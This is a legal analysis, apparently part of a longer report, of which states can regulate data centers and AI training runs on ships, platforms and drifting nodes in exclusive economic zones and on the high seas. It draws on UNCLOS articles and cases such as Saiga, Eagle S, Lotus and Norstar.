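Customs law shows how much depends on the word "installation". The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the court in Hamburg that UNCLOS created, ruled on customs law in 1999 in a case about the *Saiga*, a small tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In October 1997 the ship sold diesel to three fishing boats off Guinea. Guinean customs boats caught up with it the next day, south of Guinea's EEZ. Officers fired on the ship and wounded two people. Guinea took the cargo, and its courts convicted the master of importing fuel illegally, fined him about 15 billion Guinean francs and gave him a suspended prison sentence.

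In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, ITLOS held that a coastal state may apply its customs law to artificial islands, installations and structures in its EEZ, but that UNCLOS does not let it do so in the rest of the zone. Guinea had claimed the right to apply its customs law up to 250 kilometers from the coast, arguing that untaxed fuel sales cost a poor country a large part of its revenue. The tribunal refused to accept a general "public interest" in protecting the economy, because it would let coastal states curtail the rights of others. It also found that Guinea had failed to justify the ship's arrest as hot pursuit and that Guinean officers had used excessive force. Guinea had to pay about $2.1 million.

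Portugal can charge duty on fuel and replacement servers that a supply boat brings to a data center in its EEZ if the data center is an installation but, under *Saiga*, not if it is a Panamanian ship. The tribunal in *Saiga* refused to add a power that the treaty does not mention, so the case is also the best authority for arguing that a coastal state can't regulate computing on a foreign ship.

### The continental shelf

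Article 80 applies article 60's rules on installations, with the necessary changes, to the continental shelf. This adds little within 200 nautical miles, where article 60 already covers a seabed module. Where the shelf extends farther, article 80 lets a coastal state claim exclusive authority over a module on the outer shelf, beneath the high seas.

No tribunal has decided whether "the necessary changes" narrow the meaning of "other economic purposes" on the shelf. An operator might argue that they do, and that computing is excluded, because a coastal state's rights there concern the resources of the seabed. The coastal state would have the stronger argument, because the text of article 80 contains no such limit.

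An operator might instead describe the module as part of a submarine cable, because all states are free to lay cables on the shelf. But the cable exists to serve the module's servers, whereas cable equipment such as a repeater, which boosts the signal, exists to make the cable work. Article 79 confirms the coastal state's jurisdiction over cables used in the operation of installations under its control, so authority over the module would normally bring authority over its cable.

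### A foreign ship that stays in the zone

The hard case is a foreign-registered ship that stays in the EEZ and runs a data center. It is not an installation, at least at first, and article 58 gives all states freedom of navigation in the EEZ, along with "other internationally lawful uses of the sea related to these freedoms", such as uses associated with the operation of ships.

The flag state can argue that the coastal state's economic rights under UNCLOS concern the resources and exploitation of the zone, and computing takes no fish, oil or gravel. A ship that burns its own fuel to run its own machines uses the zone only as a location. Every modern ship runs computers, and cruise lines sell meals and entertainment in foreign EEZs without asking permission. A ship does not lose its freedom when it stops, since tankers often drift offshore for weeks while they wait for orders. Article 58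 also extends to the EEZ the high-seas rule that a ship is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state.

Tribunals have read "related" uses fairly broadly. As Sun notes, ITLOS has called it plausible that supplying fuel to other ships in the EEZ is part of freedom of navigation, and an arbitral tribunal counted protest at sea among the uses that article 58 protects. The flag state would argue that if article 58 protects a Greenpeace demonstration in the zone, it also protects a company's data processing there.

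The coastal state can argue that a ship hosting a data center is not engaged in navigation, which Sun describes as a ship's unrestricted transit through the zone between two destinations. A ship that loiters for months to serve customers on land has no second destination. Computing is also less closely tied to navigation than refuelling, which helps ships travel, or protest at sea, which the tribunal protected because protesters need ships to carry it out. Servers are on a ship only because the owner chose to put them there. The drafters also left some high seas freedoms out of article 58, including the freedom to build installations, and a ship that stays put does much the same job as an installation.

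The *Virginia G* case gives the coastal state a further argument. In August 2009 Guinea-Bissau arrested this Panamanian tanker about 60 nautical miles off its coast for refuelling foreign fishing boats without a permit. ITLOS held in 2014 that Guinea-Bissau could regulate the refuelling because it was directly connected to fishing, over which a coastal state has sovereign rights. The tribunal added that this power did not extend to refuelling in general. It also held that Guinea-Bissau went too far in confiscating the ship and its cargo, and awarded Panama damages.

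So an activity that the treaty doesn't name can come under coastal control through its connection to one that it does name. A computing ship powered by cable from an offshore wind farm would be connected to energy production in this way. A diesel-powered ship would not, and under *Virginia G* the coastal state could not use its fisheries powers to stop a tanker from refuelling it.

If neither side's rights cover the activity, article 59 provides that conflicts in the EEZ should be resolved "on the basis of equity" and in light of all the relevant circumstances, taking into account how important the interests are to the parties and to the international community as a whole. The article creates no presumption for either side. A common approach is to favor the coastal state where its economic interests are at stake and other states where communication and movement are at stake.

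Computing fits both descriptions because data centers are an industry and part of the world's communications. The strength of a coastal state's claim would then depend largely on the circumstances. Portugal would have a weak claim against a single diesel-powered ship that stopped for a week on its way to Brazil. It would have a much stronger claim against twenty ships that had operated in the same area for two years, kept trawlers out and sold their services in Lisbon. Well before the two years ended, Portugal could also argue that the ships had become installations.

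If Portugal seized a Panamanian computing ship in its EEZ, Panama could take Portugal to a tribunal, because the treaty's compulsory procedure covers complaints that a coastal state has violated freedom of navigation there.

### Does an unanchored node need a permit?

A drifting node differs from a diesel-powered ship because it takes its power from the waves. *The Jerusalem Post* relayed a claim that Panthalassa's Ocean-3 needs no permit because it isn't tethered to the seabed. The lack of a tether makes the node less likely to be an installation under article 60, but the coastal state may still have grounds to regulate it under article 56. That article gives the state sovereign rights over energy production from the water, whether or not the generator is anchored.

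However, sailing ships also take energy from the zone, and nobody thinks a yacht needs a license to use the wind. Some cargo ships now carry sails again, and some have solar panels. If a floating data center is a ship, its turbine might be just another way to power a ship's equipment.

The comparison with a yacht holds only for the energy that moves the node. A yacht uses wind to travel, which is navigation. A node uses waves to generate electricity, uses that electricity to make a product for sale, and sits in an area chosen for its waves. That looks like economic exploitation of the zone in the literal sense. Using all the electricity on board doesn't change this, just as a trawler would still be fishing if its crew ate the whole catch on board.

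A foreign node that stays in an EEZ to harvest wave energy therefore probably needs the coastal state's permission, whether or not it is a ship. A node that only crosses the zone on its way to the high seas has a good claim to freedom of navigation, even if its servers are running. The law is less clear for cases in between, such as a node that drifts in from the high seas for a month. If the node also collects oceanographic data, the coastal state may have a second ground for requiring permission, because marine scientific research in the EEZ needs its consent.

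No tribunal has heard a case on any of this. A coastal state may also decide that a 30-kilowatt machine isn't worth a dispute, or it may have no law that requires a permit.

### Boarding: the *Arctic Sunrise*

A coastal state's right to regulate an activity in its EEZ does not automatically include a right to board foreign ships. For fisheries, article 73 of UNCLOS expressly allows the state to board, inspect and arrest them. UNCLOS has no equivalent article for wave energy or installations, and the main case on what a state may do without one concerns a protest at an oil platform.

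On 18 September 2013, Greenpeace activists took inflatable boats from the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered ship, and tried to climb the *Prirazlomnaya*, a Russian platform in the Pechora Sea. The Russian coast guard detained two climbers. The next day, Russian officers boarded the ship from a helicopter while it was in the EEZ, well outside the 500-meter safety zone that article 60 allows around a platform. They took the ship to Murmansk, and Russia held all 30 people from the ship, at first on suspicion of piracy.

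The Netherlands took Russia to arbitration under UNCLOS, but Russia refused to take part. In its 2015 award, the tribunal considered the grounds on which Russia might have boarded without Dutch consent and found that none applied. Russia could not justify the boarding as a response to piracy, because piracy has to be directed against a ship and the *Prirazlomnaya* was a fixed platform. The boarding was not lawful hot pursuit either. A coastal state may chase a ship out of a safety zone for breaking the rules there, but the chase has to be continuous, and the coast guard had broken it off. Russia had also warned ships to keep three nautical miles away, but the tribunal did not accept that such a warning could enlarge the zone in which Russia had enforcement powers. In 2017 it ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million.

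The tribunal accepted that coastal states may protect their sovereign rights in the EEZ with measures that are reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and that they may act against real danger to a platform or its crew. But they have to tolerate some nuisance from protesters.

Portugal could probably use this reasoning to stop an unlicensed wave-powered node that had settled in its EEZ, because the node would be using a resource over which Portugal has sovereign rights. Its legal case would be stronger if it first asked the operator to leave and contacted the flag state. If a foreign ship did nothing but compute on its own fuel, Portugal would have no sovereign right to protect, and boarding the ship would look much like Russia's boarding.

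### The *Eagle S* and damage felt on land

A coastal state may have another basis for jurisdiction when an act on a foreign ship in the EEZ causes harm on land. Finland tried to use it after the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland on 25 December 2024 and damaged five submarine cables. When Finnish authorities contacted the ship after the first break, the crew said both anchors were up and secure. According to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, the ship then dragged one anchor for over three more hours and cut four more cables.

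EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) recounts that the Finnish authorities urged the tanker's crew to enter the territorial sea and boarded the ship there, rather than in the EEZ. Prosecutors charged the master and two officers. According to the Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), they alleged that the men had known about the anchor's poor state of repair, not that they had meant to damage the cables.

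In October 2025 the district court dismissed the case because it could not apply Finnish criminal law. Under article 97, only the flag state or the state of their nationality may prosecute a ship's officers over a collision or "other incident of navigation" outside the territorial sea. The court treated the anchor dragging as such an incident. Lawyers warned that ships with indifferent flag states could now cut cables without consequence.

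The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that judgment on 27 August 2026. Its reasoning, as the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, summarizes it, had four steps:

1. The harm occurred in Finland, so under both Finnish law and the international principle of territorial jurisdiction the alleged crime took place in Finland as well as on the ship.
2. Article 92 gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships, but does not settle whose criminal law applies to an offence that also takes place in another state. Finland and the Cook Islands therefore both had jurisdiction.
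3. Article 97 did not apply. The anchor's first fall could count as an incident of navigation, but three hours of dragging after a false report to the authorities could not.
4. Article 59 decided between the two states, and it was reasonable for Finland to hear the case because so much of the harm occurred there.

The case went back to the district court for trial, which may not happen soon. The three men have left Finland, and Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported in late October that the Supreme Court had been asked for leave to appeal.

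Finland has since won convictions in a similar case. On 5 November 2026 the district court jailed the captain of the cargo ship *Fitburg* for three and a half years and a crew member for two years and ten months. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that the ship, registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, dragged its anchor chain for about 130 kilometers and damaged two telecommunications cables. The court found that both men had acted intentionally. They dispute Finland's jurisdiction, and the captain plans to appeal.

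The second step of the appeal court's reasoning is the most open to challenge. A flag state could argue that "exclusive" jurisdiction means no other state may prosecute what happens on board unless the treaty makes an exception. The court's use of article 59 is also unusual, and choosing between two criminal courts is a smaller matter than deciding who may regulate a new industry. A tribunal hearing a dispute under UNCLOS would not have to follow the court on either point.

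If the reasoning is upheld, it would cover some of the worst uses of a computing ship. Someone who ran a ransomware attack on Finnish hospitals from servers in the EEZ would have committed a crime with effects in Finland, and article 97 would be no defense because the attack would not be an incident of navigation. The same reasoning would be much harder to apply to a company that trained an AI model without a license Finland required, since the effects in Finland might be slight or hard to trace. Finland would also need custody of a suspect. It could persuade the crew of the *Eagle S* to enter territorial waters, but a drifting node has nobody on board to persuade or arrest.

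### The US Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act

A coastal state's own statutes may not exercise all the jurisdiction that international law allows. The United States claims nearly all the powers in articles 56 and 60. President Reagan's 1983 proclamation of a US EEZ covers energy from water, currents and winds, as well as installations "having economic purposes". But the proclamation did not create a licensing system, and the main statute for structures in the zone, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, is about resources.

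The act applies to the seabed beyond state waters, which for most states end three nautical miles from the coast. It extends federal law to that seabed, to artificial islands, and to installations and other devices "permanently or temporarily attached to the seabed" to explore for, develop or produce resources. Congress added non-mineral energy resources to that wording in January 2021, which extended the act's coverage to offshore wind. The law of the nearest state fills gaps in federal law.

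On its plain wording, the statute covers neither a moored data barge beyond the three-mile line nor a drifting wave-powered node. The barge meets the attachment requirement, because moorings count, but not the purpose requirement, because computing doesn't produce a resource. The node comes close to meeting the purpose requirement, because it produces energy from waves, but it isn't attached to the seabed. A wave-powered data center on moorings would meet both requirements. In Aikido's design, which puts servers inside a floating wind turbine platform, at least the platform would also meet both.

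It is less clear whether the act covers a seabed module. An agency could argue that the act extends federal law to the seabed and therefore to a module resting on it. A company could answer that Congress would not have needed a separate clause for resource installations if the seabed clause already covered everything there. The clause on artificial islands has no purpose requirement, and around 1970 the government relied on the act to stop two groups from building on reefs off Florida. But calling a steel capsule an island would stretch the term.

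A US court has already had to interpret the resource wording for a structure that only gathered data. In the early 2000s, the developer of the Cape Wind project wanted to put up a tower in Nantucket Sound to measure wind and waves. The Army Corps of Engineers, which controls obstructions to navigation, issued a permit. Opponents sued, arguing that the act gave the Corps power only over structures for extracting resources. In *Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound v. US Department of the Army* (2005), a federal appeals court sided with the Corps. It found the text ambiguous and relied on a 1978 congressional report, according to which the Corps's authority covered all such structures whatever their purpose.

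By the same reasoning, a moored data barge or seabed module on the shelf would need a permit from the Corps. The permit would cover matters such as navigation and the environment, but would not by itself make the rest of American law apply to the facility. The Interior Department can lease parts of the shelf for energy projects other than oil and gas, but a data center that only consumes power does not clearly qualify. An old oil platform might be an easier site, because the act allows the department to approve other marine-related uses of existing facilities.

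The claim that Ocean-3 needs no permit is more plausible under this act than under the law of the sea. The act's clause on installations does not cover a hull that is not attached to the seabed. Other federal rules may still apply to Ocean-3, including those on vessels and on power generation in navigable waters.

Congress could close the gap, and it has legislated for a similar machine before. The Ocean Thermal Energy Conversion Act of 1980 requires a federal license for American "plantships". It defines these as vessels that float unmoored or move through the water, generate power from differences in ocean temperature, and may use that power on board to make a product. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had issued no licenses by 1996, when it withdrew the licensing rules for lack of interest. The act covers only energy from temperature differences, so it does not cover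 a node that runs on waves.

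## Who has authority over a computing ship on the high seas?

More than 200 nautical miles from land, a ship is almost entirely under the authority of its flag state. Article 92 of UNCLOS gives that state "exclusive jurisdiction" on the high seas, except where a treaty expressly provides otherwise, as it does for seizing pirate ships.

Under article 89, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas. *Flag States* (Barnes, 2015) traces the flag state's authority over ships there to the seventeenth century, when states came to accept that the high seas were free to all and that each ship there was subject only to its flag state.

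Under Article 96, a computing ship that a government operates for non-commercial purposes has complete immunity on the high seas from every state except its own, so the usual exceptions that let other states board a ship don't apply.

### The ship as a unit

In the *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated the ship, everything on it and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as a single entity linked to the flag state. It therefore let the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, claim compensation for crew members who were not its nationals.

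On a Panamanian computing ship, that entity would include the servers, an Indian technician on board and a Norwegian owner. It probably would not include a customer in Toronto who rents computing time, because the customer has an interest in the servers' output and not in running the ship. An owner could reply that computing is the only operation the ship exists for.

The principle mainly determines which state may bring a claim when another state harms the ship or the people connected with it. It does not make all of Panama's law binding on everyone with an interest in the ship.

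### The flag state's duties under article 94

Article 94 sets a general duty to control ships effectively in administrative, technical and social matters. The more specific duties it lists are all about seafaring.

| Duty | What it would cover on a computing ship |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of ships | The ship's name and particulars, but not its customers or what it computes |
| Ensure safe construction, equipment and seaworthiness | The weight of the server racks, the wiring and the risk of a battery fire |
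| Regulate manning, labor conditions and training | The crew, and probably technicians who work on board |
| Regulate signals, communications and collision avoidance | Safety radio, but not the data that customers send by satellite |
| Have a qualified surveyor inspect the ship before registration and at intervals | The hull, charts and navigational equipment |
| Ensure a qualified master, officers and crew | Skills in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering |
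| Hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas | Deaths, injuries and damage to ships, installations or the environment, but not a data leak |

The flag state must also follow "generally accepted international regulations" in its safety measures. These regulations include the IMO's rules on ship safety and pollution. No comparable rules exist for training AI models at sea.

A broad reading of "technical matters" in article 94 might include the servers as equipment. Even then, the flag state would have to check only that they were safe to carry, and the article sets no standard for judging what they compute. A flag state could therefore inspect the ship on schedule, certify its crew and meet every specific duty in the article without knowing what the servers were doing.

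### The flag state's own law on board

Article 94 sets a flag state's minimum duties, but the state may apply much more of its law to its ships. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a cruise ship that processes its guests' personal data in international waters. EU data protection law applies because the ship is registered in Germany.

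An AI law could work the same way. If Panama required a license for large training runs and extended that requirement to its ships, the rule would apply to them anywhere on the high seas. Panama could inspect the servers on board, fine the owner or cancel the ship's registration. Its criminal law could also cover fraud or hacking committed from the ship.

A legislature or court would first have to extend the rule to ships, as with a coastal state's law beyond the territorial sea. A state with a large ship register may also have no AI law at all, in which case it would have full authority over a training run at sea but no rule to enforce.

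### Staff who run the servers from land

The operator of a drifting node, and perhaps of a computing ship, would control much of its work from an office. Lawyers have debated a flag state's authority over such offices mainly for uncrewed ships, which operators steer or supervise from remote operation centers. That authority is difficult to determine when the center is in a country other than the flag state.

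Article 94 gives the flag state authority over the "master, officers and crew". Most writers assume that the crew includes remote operators, because they do the work a crew would do on board. Halog and Margat (2025) disagree in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*. They note that article 86 applies this part of UNCLOS to areas of the sea, and conclude that a "crew" must serve on a seagoing ship. They also doubt that the *Saiga* principle extends to a separate building on land, because ITLOS considered people and cargo physically connected with the ship.

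The argument from article 86 is not very persuasive. Article 94 already requires flag states to do things on land, such as keeping a register and surveying ships before registration, often in a shipyard. Article 86 can limit where the ship must be without limiting where the flag state may look for evidence about it.

Halog and Margat's point about enforcement is stronger. Panamanian inspectors could not enter a control room in Canada without Canada's consent, even if Panama's law applied to the people inside. The two governments could agree to allow access, but Canada could still withdraw its cooperation. The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, surveyed 12 states about foreign control centers. Some saw no legal or practical obstacle, while others raised problems such as conflicting laws and enforcement.

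Even when an autonomous ship's control center is in another state, the flag state can require the owner to provide records and access as a condition of registration, and withdraw the ship's certificates if the owner refuses. Halog and Margat therefore go too far when they conclude that a flag state may not register such a ship because the flag state could not control it effectively.

Staff who only run the servers are even harder to describe as crew. An engineer who starts a training run from an office in Oregon is not navigating, so the argument that remote operators do a crew's work does not cover that work. Panama could still make the shipowner responsible for what the servers do, but the United States would have the most direct authority over the engineer. If Panthalassa runs its nodes from its home city of Portland, US law can apply to what its staff do there, whatever flag the nodes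 fly.

### The *Lotus* case

Normally, only the flag state may enforce its law on board a ship on the high seas. Lawyers disagree about whether another state may make rules for what happens there and enforce them later on its own territory. The argument goes back to a collision in August 1926 between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*. Eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine.

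France argued that only the flag state could prosecute him. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

The court held that no state may exercise jurisdiction over a foreign ship on the high seas. A warship could not even send an officer aboard to collect evidence about a collision. But a state could still prosecute someone, in its own territory, for an act on board a foreign ship. International law left states wide discretion to do so unless a specific rule prohibited it, and the court found no such rule.

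The act in the *Lotus* case began on a French ship and took effect on a Turkish one, the *Boz-Kourt*, so both states could prosecute. The court treated the *Boz-Kourt* as if it were Turkish territory. Lawyers have since largely abandoned that fiction, partly because a ship that was territory would have its own territorial sea.

Shipowners and crews disliked the *Lotus* ruling, and later treaties reversed it for collisions, ending with article 97 of UNCLOS, the article at issue in the *Eagle S* case. *Might contain traces of Lotus* (Csernus, 2023) argues that article 97 is an exception only for collisions and other incidents of navigation, and that the ruling still applies to everything else. On that view, a state could criminalize a training run on a foreign ship and prosecute those responsible when they came ashore.

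### The *Norstar* case

ITLOS took a stricter view in 2019 in a case about the *Norstar*, a Panamanian-registered tanker with a Norwegian owner and, by 1998, a Maltese charterer. From 1994 to 1998, the tanker sold fuel through an Italian broker to large yachts in the Mediterranean, beyond the territorial seas of Italy, France and Spain. Italian investigators believed the sellers bought the fuel tax-free in Italy and supplied it to yachts that then carried it back into Italy without declaring it.

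In August 1998 an Italian prosecutor ordered the seizure of the *Norstar* and asked Spain to carry it out. Spanish authorities seized the ship at Palma de Mallorca in September. An Italian court acquitted all the defendants in 2003 and ordered the ship's release, but the owner never collected it, and it was eventually sold for scrap.

Panama sued Italy in December 2015. In *M/V “Norstar”* (2019), ITLOS decided by 15 votes to 7 that Italy had breached the freedom of navigation in article 87. It reasoned as follows:

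1. The seizure order was partly about alleged crimes in Italy, but the sale of fuel on the high seas was "a central element" of what it targeted.
2. Refuelling other vessels on the high seas is part of the freedom of navigation.
3. Exclusive flag-state jurisdiction prevents other states from enforcing their law on a foreign ship there. It also prevents them from extending their power to prescribe to the ship's "lawful activities", unless a treaty allows it.
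4. A state that extends its criminal or customs law in this way can breach article 87 even if it enforces that law only in port.

The tribunal ruled against Italy because Italy had applied its law to what the ship did at sea. It did not question Italy's right to prosecute people for crimes committed in Italy, and it rejected Panama's argument that freedom of navigation includes a right to leave port for the high seas.

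The seven dissenting judges thought Italy had not done this. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Cot, Pawlak and colleagues pointed out that Italian law did not make it a crime to sell fuel on the high seas. The prosecutor had described the sales because they connected two alleged crimes in Italy, buying the fuel tax-free under false pretences and smuggling it back into the country. They argued that a prosecutor can describe a whole scheme without claiming that every step in it is criminal.

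They also disagreed about the law. In their view, article 87 mainly protects ships from enforcement at sea. They found nothing in the treaty, its drafting history or state practice that completely prevents other states from applying criminal law to acts on the high seas. They wrote that a state may do so when part of the crime takes place on its territory or the crime has a close enough connection with that territory.

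Csernus criticizes the majority for quoting the *Lotus* judgment's statement that no state may exercise jurisdiction over foreign ships at sea while omitting the qualification that followed. He also notes that the tribunal extended the rule to the power to make laws without citing any authority and against the view of most scholars. He considers this extension unnecessary to the result, because Italy's seizure order was a step in a criminal case and not a new law.

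A court might therefore give this part of *Norstar* less weight but could not easily ignore it. The arbitral tribunal in *Enrica Lexie*, a dispute between Italy and India over the shooting of two Indian fishermen, endorsed the holding in 2020. Judge Heidar, who voted with the majority in *Norstar* and is now president of ITLOS, restated it without retreating from it in a speech in April 2026. Heidar (2026) also notes in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that the International Court of Justice has said it should give "great weight" to ITLOS's interpretations of UNCLOS.

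The *Enrica Lexie* award also shows that exclusive flag-state jurisdiction has limits when an act on one ship causes harm on another. The accused were Italian marines on an Italian tanker, and the victims were on an Indian fishing boat. The tribunal found that Italy and India both had jurisdiction over the incident, much as in the *Lotus* case, but that the marines had immunity from Indian courts.

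### A ban on an AI training run

Suppose Portugal makes it a crime to train a large AI model anywhere in the world without a Portuguese license. A company with no connection to Portugal trains one in the mid-Atlantic on a Panamanian computing ship. A month later the ship comes to Lisbon for repairs, and Portuguese police seize it because of the training run. Panama could use *Norstar* to argue that:

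1. Portugal has applied its criminal law to something a foreign ship did on the high seas. A ban on training in Portugal alone would not have done this.
2. Computing on a ship, like refuelling, is a protected use of the high seas.
3. The training run was lawful.
4. No treaty allows Portugal to apply its law to the run. Panama and Portugal could agree to one, but at present no treaty does this for AI training.
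5. The seizure in Lisbon does not avoid the breach, because Portugal is punishing conduct at sea.

In general, Portugal can best respond to the second and third steps. It would also have a stronger case if part of the crime took place in Portugal. If the company had trained the model on records stolen from a Lisbon hospital, Portugal could prosecute the theft even under the majority's approach. The dissenting judges would probably let Portugal treat the training run as part of the same crime. After *Norstar*, a careful prosecutor would build the case around the theft rather than the training run.

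Panama would also have to decide whether a case was worth bringing. In *Norstar* it waited 17 years to sue and asked for about $52 million, including interest. According to the tribunal's summary, *The M/V "Norstar" Case (Panama v. Italy)* (2019), ITLOS awarded $285,000 plus interest for the loss of the ship, and nothing for lost profits or wages. The total was about $500,000. A ship full of AI chips could be worth far more than an old tanker, so Portugal would risk a much larger award.

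### Is computing a protected use of the high seas?

Article 87 lists six freedoms of the high seas: navigation, overflight, laying cables and pipelines, building artificial islands and other installations, fishing, and scientific research. The words "inter alia" before the list mean that it is not complete.

*The High Seas* (Attard and Mallia, 2014) proposes a test for uses that article 87 of UNCLOS doesn't mention. States should accept a new use if it involves no claim to own part of the high seas, does not interfere unreasonably with other states' rights or with the international seabed, and breaks no specific rule in UNCLOS. A single computing ship would pass easily. Attard and Mallia also think that in a dispute the objecting state should have to show that the use fails to give due regard to others. That burden of proof would put a computing ship in a stronger position than it has in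 the exclusive economic zone, where article 59 creates no presumption for either side.

It is harder to argue that computing is part of navigation. Heidar reads *Norstar* to mean that freedom of navigation includes other lawful uses of the high seas, notably commercial ones. But his example is refuelling, which he describes as crucial to international shipping. Computing differs from refuelling in that respect, as it does in the EEZ. Some of the computing on board would help to navigate the ship, but Portugal's ban would not target that computing.

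Panama might not need to win this argument, because article 92 puts the ship itself under the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction and does not limit that protection to ships that are navigating in a narrow sense. In *Norstar*, the tribunal considered Panama's claim under article 87 and used article 92 to interpret article 87. In a new case, Panama could base its claim on both articles.

### What does "lawful" mean if the flag state has no rule?

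The tribunal in *Norstar* did not explain which law determines whether an activity is "lawful". It had little need to, because Italy agreed that refuelling at sea was "a completely lawful activity" under Italian law. Portugal would not agree that an unlicensed training run was lawful, so it could argue that *Norstar* doesn't apply. The dissenting judges noted that the majority's wording seems to leave states free to regulate *unlawful* activities on foreign ships.

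If Portuguese law determined what was lawful, however, any state could remove the protection by banning the activity. That is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's statement that a state breaches article 87 when it "criminalizes activities carried out by foreign ships" on the high seas without a treaty basis.

The flag state's law is a more plausible standard. If Panama had no rule on AI training, the run would be lawful because Panamanian law did not prohibit it. Csernus observes that every activity is lawful in this sense until someone regulates it. The lack of a flag-state rule would then protect the ship from other states' rules, which is what an operator looking for a permissive register would want.

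International law is another possible standard, and it would fit the tribunal's role of interpreting a treaty. It would usually lead to the same result, because no general rule of international law prohibits training a large AI model. The result could differ for a ship that launched cyberattacks on another state's hospitals, since the attacks could violate international law even if the flag state had no law against them.

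Panama therefore has the better argument under *Norstar* if Portugal's only objection is that the ship trained a model without a license. But the tribunal has not decided a case in which the states disagreed about whether the activity was lawful, and a court that followed the dissent could rule for Portugal.

### A state's own nationals and companies

Portugal would have a much stronger case against a Portuguese company. Several UNCLOS articles assume that people remain subject to their own state's law on the high seas. Article 97 lets a state prosecute its nationals after a collision, even if the ship has a foreign flag. Article 113 requires each state to punish cable-breaking by its ships and by any "person subject to its jurisdiction". Article 117 requires states to take conservation measures for their nationals who fish on the high seas.

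The EU uses this kind of authority against illegal fishing. Its 2008 regulation prohibits nationals under its member states' jurisdiction from working on, operating or owning vessels on the EU's blacklist, including foreign-registered ones.

Panama could object to a similar rule on AI training because *Norstar* forbids "any act which subjects activities of a foreign ship" on the high seas to another state's jurisdiction, unless a treaty expressly allows it. On that reading, articles 97, 113 and 117 are exceptions for collisions, cables and fishing, with none for computing. But article 117 tells states to use authority they already have over their nationals, so it does not look like a grant of new power. *Norstar* also concerned the seizure of a ship and the application of Italian law to the ship's activities, not a general rule for Italian citizens.

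Portugal could reduce the risk further by regulating what the company does on land. It could prohibit companies in Portugal from ordering, financing or remotely operating an unlicensed training run, and fine those that do. The prohibited act would then take place in Portugal, and it would not need to seize the ship.

Such rules would not stop a foreign company from using the same ship without help from Portugal. Foreign subsidiaries are a harder case because states disagree about how far a parent company's home state may regulate them. The United States applies its Cuba sanctions to foreign companies that Americans own or control, and a 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with some of those sanctions.

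## Can a platform on the high seas be outside every state's jurisdiction?

Article 92's rule of exclusive flag-state jurisdiction applies only to ships. A data center on the high seas could instead be a platform, meaning a structure that stands on the seabed or a moored floating one that doesn't count as a ship. UNCLOS lets states build such platforms but does not specify which state governs them.

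### The freedom to build

Article 87(1)(d) of UNCLOS gives all states the freedom "to construct artificial islands and other installations permitted under international law", subject to its rules on the continental shelf. The 1958 High Seas Convention, which still binds the United States, did not list this freedom. Soons (1974), in *Artificial Islands and Installations in International Law*, described two readings of the 1958 convention. Either it allowed only the unlisted uses that international law had expressly recognized, or it allowed every use that international law did not clearly condemn. He preferred the second reading. States had long accepted lighthouses on submerged rocks and fishing gear fixed in the seabed, although both occupied parts of the high seas permanently. UNCLOS settled the question for its parties by adding the freedom to the list.

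Article 88 limits this freedom by reserving the high seas for peaceful purposes, and a state that builds there must also have due regard for other states' interests. Oude Elferink (2013), in *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures*, suggests using the detailed rules on EEZ installations and deep-sea mining platforms to work out what due regard requires, unless states have developed a different practice. Under that approach, a state would have to give notice of the platform, maintain warnings and keep it out of essential sea lanes.

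The freedom to build platforms on the high seas belongs to states, not companies. Soons concluded that a private builder can rely on it only under the authority of a state that accepts responsibility. Without that authority, the builder could not invoke the freedom against a foreign government, and no state would have a duty to protect the builder.

Fateh seems to disagree in *Is seasteading the high seas a legal possibility?*, arguing that because the law of the sea addresses states, it does not prohibit private communities from simply existing in international waters. But both views can be right. A company might break no rule by mooring a platform in mid-ocean on its own authority, yet have no right of its own under article 87 if a foreign navy towed the platform away. The company's home state could take up the complaint but would not have to.

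### Which state governs the platform?

In 1973 Belgium proposed filling this gap by placing any artificial island or fixed installation beyond the continental shelf under the planned international seabed organization, which could authorize a state to build it and delegate jurisdiction to that state. Soons supported the idea and drafted his own version. Ecuador, Panama and Peru proposed a freedom to build, in almost the same words as the current article 87, and a second article that would have made platforms subject to international regulations. UNCLOS includes the freedom to build, but not the second article or Belgium's scheme.

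Three kinds of state could claim authority over a computing platform, and each can point to articles written for other activities.

| State | Support in UNCLOS | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State that registered the platform | Article 109 lets an installation's "State of registry" prosecute illegal broadcasting from it; article 262 requires research installations to display their state of registry | No article requires a computing platform to have a registry |
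| State that authorized or built it | Article 87 gives the freedom to build to states; article 209 covers mining installations that operate under a state's authority | A company may build without any state's authority |
| Home state of the owner or operator | Article 109 lets a state prosecute its nationals for illegal broadcasting; article 139 makes states responsible for seabed mining by their nationals | Several states may have a claim at once |

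McDonough Monroy infers from articles 208 and 214 that the state that deploys the platform has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Those articles are weak support because they concern a coastal state's duty to control pollution from seabed activities and installations under its own jurisdiction. Article 209 is closer because it requires states to control pollution from installations "of their registry or operating under their authority", but it covers only installations used for deep-sea mining.

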